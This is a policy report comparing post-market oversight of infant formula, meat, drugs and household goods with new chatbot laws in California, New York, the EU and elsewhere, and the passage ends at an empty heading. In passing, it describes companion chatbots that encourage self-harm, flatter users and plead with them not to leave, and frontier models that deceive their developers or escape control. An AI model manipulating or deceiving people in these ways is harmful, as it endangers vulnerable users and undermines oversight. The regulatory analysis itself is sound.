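# Inspection, incident reporting and recall for consumer chatbots: lessons from food, product and drug safety

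## How food, consumer products and medicines are checked after sale

Post-market oversight is the work public authorities do on products already on sale, mainly through inspection, the reporting of harms, and recall. Governments built these mechanisms over the twentieth century, one industry at a time and often after a disaster. Proposals to extend them to chatbots are recent. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings policy brief, argues that regulators should be able to recall companion chatbots. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting the harms that AI models cause once they are in use.

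A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses like a human, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Replika and Character.AI are specialised examples. Bernstein also counts ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI because they now have companion features, and many legal definitions also cover general assistants. The operator is the company that makes a chatbot available to the public, whether or not it built the underlying model.

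### The ByHeart infant formula recall

ByHeart, a small American maker of powdered infant formula, went through inspection, incident reporting and recall within three years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and nearly 80% of the US food supply, inspected the company between December 2022 and February 2023 and sent it a warning letter in August 2023. Food Safety News' *FDA warned infant formula maker about unsanitary plant conditions* reproduces parts of the letter. ByHeart's plant in Reading, Pennsylvania, has not operated since September 2023. Inspectors found less to object to at the two plants that kept operating. According to FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025), an inspection in Allerton, Iowa, in February 2025 found manufacturing deficiencies that the agency left the company to correct, and one in Portland, Oregon, in March 2025 found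 nothing that called for action. In FDA's *Clostridium botulinum/Infant Formula/Nov 2025 Executive Incident Summary* (2026), however, staff graded the Iowa plant as needing no action either.

The warning came from hospitals treating infant botulism, a rare illness in which bacterial spores grow in a baby's gut and produce a toxin that weakens the muscles, including those used for breathing in severe cases. California's health department supplies the antitoxin, so it learns of cases from across the country. From 1 August to 10 November 2025, 84 infants received treatment. Of these, 36 had consumed some powdered formula, and 15 of the 36 had consumed ByHeart, a brand with about 1% of US formula sales. If cases had been proportional to sales, fewer than one of the 36 would have consumed it. Drug regulators call such a pattern a signal, meaning that it suggests a possible new harm and warrants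 further study but does not establish the cause.

Federal disease investigators alerted FDA on Friday 7 November. On a call at eight that evening, FDA asked ByHeart to recall two lots. The company agreed the next day, and on 11 November it extended the recall to everything it sold. But a month later FDA was still receiving reports of recalled formula on shop shelves, and on 12 December it sent warning letters to four major retailers.

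Investigators counted 48 ill infants in 17 states, all of whom went to hospital and none of whom died. The earliest illness began on 24 December 2023, nearly two years before the recall and more than a year before the two plants' 2025 inspections. The bacteria were found in milk powder that ByHeart had bought from outside, but how they got there is still unknown. According to FDA's *Post-Outbreak Response Activities*, four more infants fell ill in the summer of 2026 after consuming another brand, Nara Organics, whose milk came from the same suppliers. Inspectors visiting a factory can check whether it is clean and keeps proper records, but they are less likely to detect spores that survive pasteurisation and arrive inside an ingredient.

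### Inspection

An inspection is a check by a public authority with legal power to enter, test or demand records. An audit is a check by a private body, which the company under review usually chooses and pays. Supermarkets often require their suppliers to be audited. The auditor works under a contract, so it can refuse a certificate but cannot seize goods or shut a plant.

FDA's power of entry comes from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which Congress passed after a poisonous liquid medicine killed about a hundred people. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, an officer who presents credentials and a written notice may, at reasonable times, enter any place that makes, packs or holds food and examine its equipment, materials, containers and labels. Because the officer hands over the notice on arrival, FDA can make unannounced inspections. It does so in the United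 States but generally not abroad. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that foreign trips cost more and that an inspector who arrives without warning may find the plant idle. According to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a routine domestic inspection takes one to four days.

The inspector reviews what the agency knows about the plant, walks through it and watches how people work. An inspector who takes a sample must leave a receipt. Before leaving, the inspector must also give the person in charge a written list of any conditions that suggest contaminated or insanitary food. Which company records the inspector may see depends on the product. For prescription drugs and medical devices, the inspector may see all records that bear on a violation. Access is narrower and conditional for most food, but a separate clause lets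 inspectors see the safety records required for infant formula. Inspectors may not see pricing data or most personnel data.

GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) describes the FDA Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 as a shift from reacting to foodborne illness to preventing it. The act bases inspection frequency on risk, requiring a visit at least every three years to high-risk food plants and every five years to the rest. At the end of fiscal year 2023, the inspection list held about 75,000 domestic plants, more than 17,000 of them high-risk. A 2022 law requires yearly inspections of plants that make infant formula, and FDA (2023) counted 47 of these in the fiscal year just ended.

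After the visit, FDA gives the plant one of three grades. "No action indicated" closes the matter. "Voluntary action indicated" means that the inspector recorded a violation and the agency leaves the correction to the company; GAO gives the example of a seafood plant with a leaking roof and dust in a refrigeration unit. "Official action indicated" is the most severe grade, given for instance to a plant that lacks a required food safety plan. FDA then usually sends a warning letter. If that fails, the agency can go to court to have goods seized or production stopped. Since 2011 it has also had broader power to suspend a plant's registration if the plant's food is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. A plant may not sell food while its registration is suspended.

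Meat plants are inspected far more often than the food plants that FDA oversees. The Federal Meat Inspection Act of 1906, passed amid public disgust at the Chicago packing houses, put government inspectors inside slaughterhouses, where they remain today. According to budget notes from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), staff from its Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) are present at all domestic slaughter, check every carcass, and visit each processing plant at least once per shift. Under a federal rule reprinted by FindLaw, the inspector in charge can also order a plant to slow its line. USDA reports that in 2025 FSIS had 7,259 permanent field staff for 7,100 establishments and inspected 160 million head of livestock and 9.9 billion poultry carcasses. By comparison, FDA made or attempted about 8,350 routine domestic food inspections a year between 2018 and 2023, enough to reach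 roughly one plant in nine.

Constant presence also gives FSIS a sanction that FDA lacks. A meat plant cannot lawfully ship its products without inspection, so FSIS can stop production by withdrawing its inspectors. It did this in July 2024 at a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, after a *Listeria* outbreak in which 61 people fell ill and 10 died. Inspectors had long been recording problems there. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) lists meat residue on equipment, condensation dripping on exposed food, and cracked floors. Each time, the plant had to restore sanitary conditions, and production continued. According to the review, inspectors need better training and tools to recognise when repeated violations amount to a systemic failure. The problem at Jarratt therefore lay more in how officials acted on the findings than in a shortage of inspection.

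European law is broadly similar to American law. EU rules on official food controls require regular checks, normally without notice, and how often they happen depends on the risk. In the UK, local councils rather than a national agency inspect most shops, restaurants and food manufacturers.

In both the US and the EU, some checks on medical devices combine the commercial relationship of an audit with some of the discipline of an inspection. The U.S. Code allows eligible makers of higher-risk devices to pick an inspector from a list of private organisations that FDA has accredited. The organisation must have no financial tie to any manufacturer and must disclose conflicts of interest every year, and FDA checks it periodically. The EU relies more on private organisations. "Notified bodies", which the manufacturer chooses and pays, certify most devices above the lowest risk class and must audit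 the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. People have long disputed how independent inspectors can be when the companies they inspect choose them, and field experiments have since tested this.

### Reporting

An adverse event is a harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Pharmacovigilance is the collection and analysis of adverse events for medicines on sale. It took its modern form after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. The United States responded with the drug amendments of 1962, which required companies to report adverse events to the FDA. Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964.

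If a patient develops liver failure while taking a new prescription drug, the patient or the doctor can report it directly to FDA by filling in a short form for MedWatch, the agency's reporting programme. They can also tell the company. US law generally requires neither of them to report, so regulators call these reports "spontaneous", meaning that people chose to send them and they weren't collected in a planned study.

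When a drug company learns of an adverse event, its safety staff first check that they have the minimum for a valid report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an event. They then classify the event. It is serious if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if it needed medical intervention to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. The company must report an event that is both serious and unexpected to FDA within 15 calendar days of first learning of it, and significant new information starts another 15 days. Other events go into periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. The company must report even if it does not believe its drug was to blame. Under the regulation,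 a report is not an admission that the drug was to blame, so companies have less legal reason to withhold one.

Both routes end in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), a database that reviewers search for signals. A signal may lead to a formal study, a new warning on the label, limits on who may take the drug, or its withdrawal. Analysts cannot calculate the rate of a harm from reports alone, because the reports don't show how many events went unreported or how many people took the drug.

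European rules require more reporting. Companies must report all serious suspected reactions within 15 days, whether or not the label already lists them, and non-serious ones within 90 days if they occur in the EU. In Britain, doctors and pharmacists can send Yellow Cards to the medicines regulator, and patients have been able to since 2005. For new medicines, which carry a black triangle on the leaflet, the regulator asks for reports of every suspected reaction, however mild.

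None of this requires a new agency. Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing regulators could act on many of the AI risks that a reporting system uncovered, and that the reports would also reveal where no regulator has the power to intervene.

### Recall

In a recall, a maker removes or repairs a product already sold, either by choice or under an order. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for toys, furniture, appliances and most other household goods in the United States. Congress created it in 1972, after a national commission had estimated that household products injured 20 million Americans a year. The CPSC does not approve goods before sale, and it has no program of routine factory visits comparable to those of the food agencies. It depends heavily on what companies disclose.

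Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The Commission's regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether its information meets the test may investigate first, ordinarily for no more than ten working days. The 24 hours therefore start when the company has, or should have had, reportable information, not when it receives the first complaint.

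Commission staff and the company then usually negotiate a remedy (repair, replacement or refund) and the text of a public notice. If the company refuses, the CPSC can order a recall, but only after offering a formal hearing, and a contested case can take years. In the meantime, section 6(b) of the same act restricts what the agency may tell the public. Before disclosing information that would identify a manufacturer, the agency must normally give the company at least 15 days to comment and take reasonable steps to ensure that the disclosure is accurate and fair. It can shorten the wait if it finds that public health and safety require it. Information that a company has itself reported under section 15(b) is better protected. It generally stays confidential until the company consents or accepts a remedy, the agency files a complaint, or the agency publishes a finding that safety requires disclosure.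 This confidentiality is a deliberate trade-off. It encourages companies to report early, but consumers may keep using a product that the regulator already has on file as dangerous. The EU puts more weight on disclosure. Its Safety Gate website publishes alerts on dangerous products, typically with the brand and a photograph, and national authorities can order recalls under the General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024.

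FDA's powers are a patchwork, because Congress added them product by product.

| Product | Can a US authority order a recall? | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumer products | Yes, CPSC, after a hearing | 1972 |
| Infant formula | Yes, FDA | 1980 |
| Vaccines and other biological products | Yes, FDA | 1986 |
| Medical devices | Yes, FDA | 1990 |
| Tobacco products | Yes, FDA | 2009 |
| Most other food under FDA | Yes, FDA | 2011 |
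| Medicines that are controlled substances, such as opioids | Yes, FDA | 2018 |
| Cosmetics | Yes, FDA | 2022 |
| Most other medicines | No; FDA requests a recall | – |
| Meat and poultry | No; FSIS requests a recall | – |

Under the 2011 act, FDA can order a food recall only if it finds a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated, or fails to declare a major allergen, and that it will cause serious harm or death. It must then offer the company the chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company declines, FDA can order it to stop distribution, hold an informal hearing, and then order the recall. ByHeart agreed to a recall within a day, so FDA did not order one.

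FDA cannot order a company to recall an ordinary medicine. If a company refuses to recall a contaminated blood-pressure pill, FDA can warn the public, ask a court to seize the stock, or begin the slow process of withdrawing approval. In the EU, national authorities must make sure a medicine is withdrawn if it proves harmful.

Meat is the other gap, because FSIS has no authority to mandate a recall, according to USDA's *FSIS Terminology White Paper*. Plants must notify FSIS within 24 hours of learning that adulterated or mislabelled product has entered commerce, and FSIS can detain the goods and have them seized. Those powers seem to be enough for recalls to happen. USDA counted 37 in 2025, covering more than 72 million pounds of meat and poultry. Of these, 33 were in Class I, the class for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

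Bernstein argues from the general pattern that the power to order a recall has most of its effect without being used, because companies that know about it test more carefully and recall products voluntarily. Meat recalls complicate this argument slightly, since FSIS gets companies to recall products voluntarily without having the power to order it. But FSIS can seize the products and stop the plant, so some credible threat seems to be necessary, even if it isn't a recall order.

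### How a chatbot differs from a can of formula

All these procedures are designed for products that stay the same after leaving the factory. A chatbot is a service that runs on the operator's own or rented servers, and the operator can change the model, its instructions or its filters for every user at once, as often as it likes. In one respect this makes correction far easier, because a rollback, the replacement of the current version with an earlier one, leaves no faulty copies in use unless people have downloaded the model's files and run them themselves. It also makes evidence easier to lose. ByHeart kept sealed cans from past batches, and laboratories could test them after the babies fell ill. The version of a chatbot that a user talked to in March may no longer exist by May unless the operator has kept a copy together with the settings used at the time.

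A chatbot's answers also vary. The same question can get a careful reply once and a dangerous one the next time, and the reply may depend on weeks of earlier conversation. Food safety has a milder version of this problem. ByHeart found the bacterium in only six of 36 samples of its formula, and FDA warned that a negative test did not rule out contamination. But formula comes in numbered batches, so an inspector can take more samples from the same batch. When a chatbot remembers its user, each long relationship is in effect unique, so an inspector has no equivalent batch to sample.

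A drug company does not normally know who takes its pills, but the doctor and pharmacist do. People use chatbots alone, often to discuss things they have told nobody else, with no professional involved. The operator may hold a transcript of the entire conversation, while the doctor, parents and regulator typically have no record of it. An inspector would therefore need access to logs and test results more than entry to the premises. The U.S. Code provides a partial precedent by letting FDA demand records from drug and device makers in electronic form, before a visit or in place of one, though those records were seldom as intimate as a teenager's conversations with a chatbot.

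The hardest difference to address may be the nature of the harm. Botulism has a laboratory test and a recognisable course, and an affected infant ends up in hospital. Bernstein sorts the harms of companion chatbots into three layers. The first is missing guardrails, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm. The second is design that fosters dependence through flattery and pleas not to leave, and the third is the gradual loss of social skills, particularly in children. A single transcript can document the first, but the third would take years to show, in people who have many other reasons to be lonely. Bernstein cites research in which moderate use had some advantages but heavy use was associated with more loneliness and lower well-being. This could mean that heavy use harms people, or that lonely people use chatbots more.

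There is also no agreed definition of a contaminated conversation. Ready-to-eat meat containing *Listeria* is unlawful to sell, and the inspector need not weigh its benefits. A companion chatbot is closer to a medicine, since it may harm one user and help another. Bernstein notes a study in which 3% of participants said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. But US law treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and the makers of companion chatbots generally market them for companionship.

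## What the law now requires of chatbot companies

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states in 2026. Most of the laws that have passed govern how a chatbot may behave and what its operator must tell users. A few also require risk assessments, audits or reports of the kind familiar to food and drug companies. None of the main American laws lets officials inspect a chatbot as FDA inspects an infant formula plant, or order a recall. EU authorities do have such powers, but few legal requirements apply to an ordinary chatbot.

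In the table, "pre-release assessment" means a study of risks that a company must complete before it offers a new chatbot or model to the public.

| Law | Inspection | Audit | Incident reporting | Recall | Pre-release assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No | No | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | No; injured users can seek an injunction | No |
| California SB 1119 | No | Every two years, first due by 2029, for large operators that admit children | Complaints from the public to the operator and the Attorney General | No; the Attorney General can seek an injunction | Yes, by the operator |
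| New York S9051-B | No | No | Complaints from the public to the Attorney General | No, but a court can shut a chatbot down | No |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Catastrophic incidents, within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | No | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| EU AI Act: most chatbots | Yes, including unannounced and under cover | No | No | Yes, if the chatbot breaks the act | No |
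| EU AI Act: largest general-purpose models | Yes; the Commission can demand documents and test the model | No | Serious incidents, including a single death | Yes | Yes |

### California's SB 243

California enacted SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, regardless of how the company markets it. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose assistants, since a system qualifies if it remembers its users and can meet their social needs when they ask. The definition excludes customer-service bots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that talk only about the game.

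Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator may not let its companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users in crisis to a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. Maintaining the protocol is formally a condition of doing business, like registering a food plant, but no agency approves the protocol or tests whether the chatbot follows it.

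From 1 July 2027 operators must also report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of California's health department. They must state how many times their chatbots referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may contain nothing else, so it won't cover what happened to those users. The office publishes the data. Drug companies, by contrast, report serious and unexpected events individually.

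SB 243 relies mainly on injured users to enforce it. They can sue for an injunction and for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law protects users under 18, and most of its duties apply to operators that let children use their chatbots. An operator must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. By default, a child's account keeps no memory between conversations, sends no push notifications, and is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest and discouraging a child from taking breaks.

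Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's protections for known minors, such as a break reminder every three hours. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text filed with the Secretary of State, which sets no delayed start for the deletion. The old protections therefore end when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the new ones begin only on 1 July. California appears to have weaker rules for children in the first half of 2027 than in 2026.

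**Risk assessment.** Before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children of foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must summarise its tests for each harm and describe its methods. If it used only public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, it must justify the lack of other tests. It must then take and document reasonable measures against each risk it found.

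A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. The law leaves operators to make the first judgement about whether a change is substantial, which matters because they adjust their systems constantly. Unlike the maker of a new medicine, an operator does not have to send its assessment to anyone or wait for approval. All it must publish is a high-level child safety policy.

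**Audits.** Existing operators must have an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. Operators also need an audit before a substantial modification if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, which gives them a reason not to find one. Until 2032, operators whose gross revenue was below $500 million in the previous year are exempt from the audit rules. That probably exempts specialised companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, while OpenAI, Google and Meta will need audits.

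The chaptered text of Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit section. The second applies if AB 1405, a law on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September, so the second version should apply. It omits the first version's detailed independence rules and its requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 makes up for some of this. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires auditors to register with the state and bars them from auditing a company if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. It also bars them from seeking a job with the company during the audit.

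The state must set up the register by 1 January 2029. The first audits are due by the same date, so an auditor who finishes in 2028 may have had no register to join. Operators will still choose and pay their auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed AB 1405 and a related bill, SB 813, because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both bills.

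The Attorney General normally receives only the operator's own summary of the audit. A company officer must attest that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause", which the statute does not define, and the operator may make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and privacy. The report stays confidential, although the Attorney General may use it for enforcement. The operator publishes a high-level summary on its website. After an FDA inspection, by comparison, the agency's own officer writes the findings.

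Many descriptions of Adam's Law make it sound stricter than it is, because legislators cut the bill back over the summer. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119* (2026) covers an April version, under which the Attorney General would have written regulations and published a yearly report on the audits. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) shows that in June the bill still required yearly audits and sent every report to the Attorney General. The final text contains none of these provisions and does not require yearly risk assessments either, although GovBuddy's own summary and Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) both mention them.

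The closest equivalent to adverse event reporting is a pair of complaint channels. Each operator must let third parties report child safety incidents to it, and by 1 January 2028 the Attorney General must open a channel for consumers' complaints about companion chatbots. The operator does not have to pass on the reports it receives. A drug company must report an unexpected death to the FDA, but an operator that learns that a child died because of conversations with its chatbot does not have to tell the state.

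The company does have to notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in a form that others can read. Investigators should then at least have a transcript, which partly solves the problem of lost evidence. But the rule does not cover the model version and settings used, so investigators may be unable to find out whether the chatbot would do the same again.

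**Penalties.** Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Only the Attorney General can seek an injunction on the state's behalf. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, the default settings and the measures against harmful behaviour. They cannot sue over a missing risk assessment or audit, so enforcing those duties is left to prosecutors.

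### New York's S9051-B

New York's S9051-B restricts particular kinds of chatbot behaviour. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill as passed, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that an operator may offer only to users it has determined, by a permitted method, not to be minors. These include outputs that suggest the chatbot is human, claim a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user, encourage secrecy or promote suicide. The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, including general assistants as well as companions. Systems that can respond only on a narrow topic, such as customer service, are exempt.

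This list is a first attempt to define a contaminated conversation, and testers could check much of it from outside by talking to the chatbot. But flattery has no threshold that a laboratory can measure. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Gluck says that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to say where ordinary responsiveness ends. The Business Council of New York State objected that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

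One clause could make minors less safe. When the user is a minor, a chatbot may not use information about the user's mental health that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, this would stop it from considering a suicidal remark made the day before. California's limit on memory has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

The Attorney General enforces the New York law and must run a website for complaints. Courts can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, confiscate profits and order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Levy reports that courts could also shut a chatbot down, which would have nearly the same effect as a recall. Because the Attorney General can ask for preliminary relief, a judge could act before a full trial. But the state would first have to learn of the problem,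 and the law does not provide for inspections, audits or company reports that would reveal it.

### What the other state laws share

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, before New York and California added their latest ones. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also require protections for minors, such as blocking sexually explicit content and limiting emotional manipulation. Several forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

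These shared rules mostly concern design and include no inspection, audit or recall. The states differ in how strict their design requirements are. Oregon requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide what the chatbot does when a user remains suicidal after it has offered crisis resources. Most states ask for "reasonable measures" to protect minors, which is comparable to requiring a food plant to follow a hygiene plan. Connecticut forbids operators to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Because a chatbot's answers vary, almost any chatbot may be capable of an occasional harmful one, so the scope of Connecticut's ban will depend largely on how courts interpret "reasonably foreseeable".

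### The attorneys general's demand for recall procedures

The most direct borrowing from product safety is in a letter that a bipartisan coalition of 42 state and territorial attorneys general sent on 9 December 2025 to 13 addressees, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and Replika (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The letter linked chatbots to several deaths, including the suicides of two teenagers, and asked the companies to commit to 16 demands by 16 January 2026.

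One of the letter's demands was for "well-documented recall procedures with provable track records of success", which companies should use if they cannot stem dangerous outputs that flatter or mislead users. The footnote refers to the CPSC's checklist for recalling household goods. The letter also called for independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, a public log of incidents and corrections, and a published response timeline, with 24 hours as its example for high-risk outputs. Companies were also to notify users who may have been exposed to harmful outputs. This would be equivalent to a recall notice, and should be easier for a chatbot than for formula because the operator usually knows who its users are.

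The letter does not specify how many dangerous outputs should trigger a recall, or who decides that a company has failed to stem them. It is also not law, and the attorneys general relied on existing duties to warn of risks, to avoid marketing defective products and to refrain from unfair or deceptive practices. Lacking a recall procedure does not automatically breach any of these duties, but it might count against a company in a lawsuit. Such suits are under way, and eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026. Of the letter's main demands, California has since enacted a weaker version of the audits. Neither California nor New York has enacted Bernstein's proposed power to order recalls.

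### Why the frontier laws miss harm to one user

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

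The definition of an incident excludes most harm to individual users. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The other categories cover stolen or altered model files that lead to death or injury, and models that deceive their developer in ways that increase catastrophic risk.

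If a teenager died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, that one death would be far below the threshold of 50. The other categories would not fit either if nobody had stolen the model and the developer could still control it as usual. Fifty such deaths in a year would probably not qualify, because they would not be a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar scope and a 72-hour deadline. Both laws target companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and FKKS's *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation* also mentions a threshold of $500 million. Neither law would usually cover a companion app that rents its model from another company. Still, California now has an office that receives reports from AI companies and keeps them out of the public record. Extending the reporting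 duty to cover harm to individual users would mainly require a wider definition of an incident and enough staff to handle many more reports.

### Federal bills and preemption

Congress could still replace much of this state law with a national standard. By August 2026, according to Gluck and Fryc, the House had passed the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. The committee version of the KIDS Act included a chatbot bill with many of the states' most common ideas, including, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, transparency requirements, mandatory breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use and mental health safeguards. If Congress adopted such a standard and barred the states from going further, California could lose its audit requirement before the first audit was due.

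President Donald Trump has pressed for a single national standard since December 2025, when he signed an executive order on state AI laws (Fox Rothschild, *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs*, 2025). Only an act of Congress or a valid federal rule can preempt, or displace, state law, so the order does not cancel any state statute. It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it exempts child safety protections from the preemptive legislation it asks the administration to draft. That exemption puts Adam's Law and S9051-B in a stronger position than rules for adult users, at least politically. Leading AI executives met Trump in September 2026 and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

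### The European Union

The EU regulates AI largely through product law, which gives its authorities powers that the American chatbot laws do not provide. The Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, which also applies to toys and machinery, lets national authorities enter business premises, make unannounced inspections and obtain samples under a cover identity. If a product breaks the rules, they can order it withdrawn from sale or recalled from users. The AI Act of 2024 extends these powers to AI systems and lets officials carry out unannounced inspections and undercover sampling remotely. The obvious way to sample a chatbot would be to open a test account and pose as an ordinary user.

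But these officials have few rules to enforce against most chatbots. The AI Act's detailed requirements cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companion chatbots and general assistants normally fall outside both groups. Their operators must make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Operators also may not use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age, in ways that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that pressures a lonely 14-year-old to stay online might break that rule, but the authority would have to prove the distortion and the likely harm. The act has no specific standard for how a chatbot should answer a suicidal message.

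The European Commission's AI Office supervises assistants built on the operator's own model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities generally supervise companion apps built on another company's model.

Article 73 of the act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten days of learning of a death. This requirement was to apply from 2 August 2026. But in the spring EU lawmakers reached political agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the act (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026). The amendments move the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then Article 73 has little to apply to, and even afterwards it will not cover most companion chatbots.

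A separate duty, more relevant to the largest assistants, has applied since August 2025. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission has had the power to enforce this since August 2026. A single death, or serious harm to one person's health, counts as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. The voluntary code of practice for these companies sets reporting deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health.

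A suicide that SB 53 leaves out could therefore be reportable in the EU. But an AI company, unlike a drug company, can avoid reporting by concluding that its model played no part. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which would affect every chatbot that depends on it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume the product was defective. These orders could reveal conversation logs and test results that no regulator has asked for, but only after someone has been harmed and has sued.

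### The United Kingdom, Australia and China

Whether Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works. The act applies to search services and to services on which users share content with each other. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that this includes chatbots that search the web and platforms on which people share chatbots they have made. Private conversations with other chatbots were largely outside the act, and in February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap for illegal content. Companies the act covers must assess risks before making a significant change to their service. Ofcom can demand information from them, inspect their premises, and require them to pay for a report by an outside expert.

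Australia relies on industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner can enforce. Since March 2026 these have required operators of companion chatbots to protect children from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm. The commissioner can also order a company to explain in writing how it keeps users safe, and did so with four companion chatbot companies in October 2025. This is a limited form of inspection, because the commissioner learns only what the company reports.

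China has the most extensive checks before release. Under rules on generative AI in force since August 2023, operators whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the state. Officials can inspect these services and require explanations of the training data and algorithms. Separate rules for human-like companion services took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required another security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. China's assessments also cover political content, so passing one is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for a vulnerable user.

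## Randomised trials of inspections and audits

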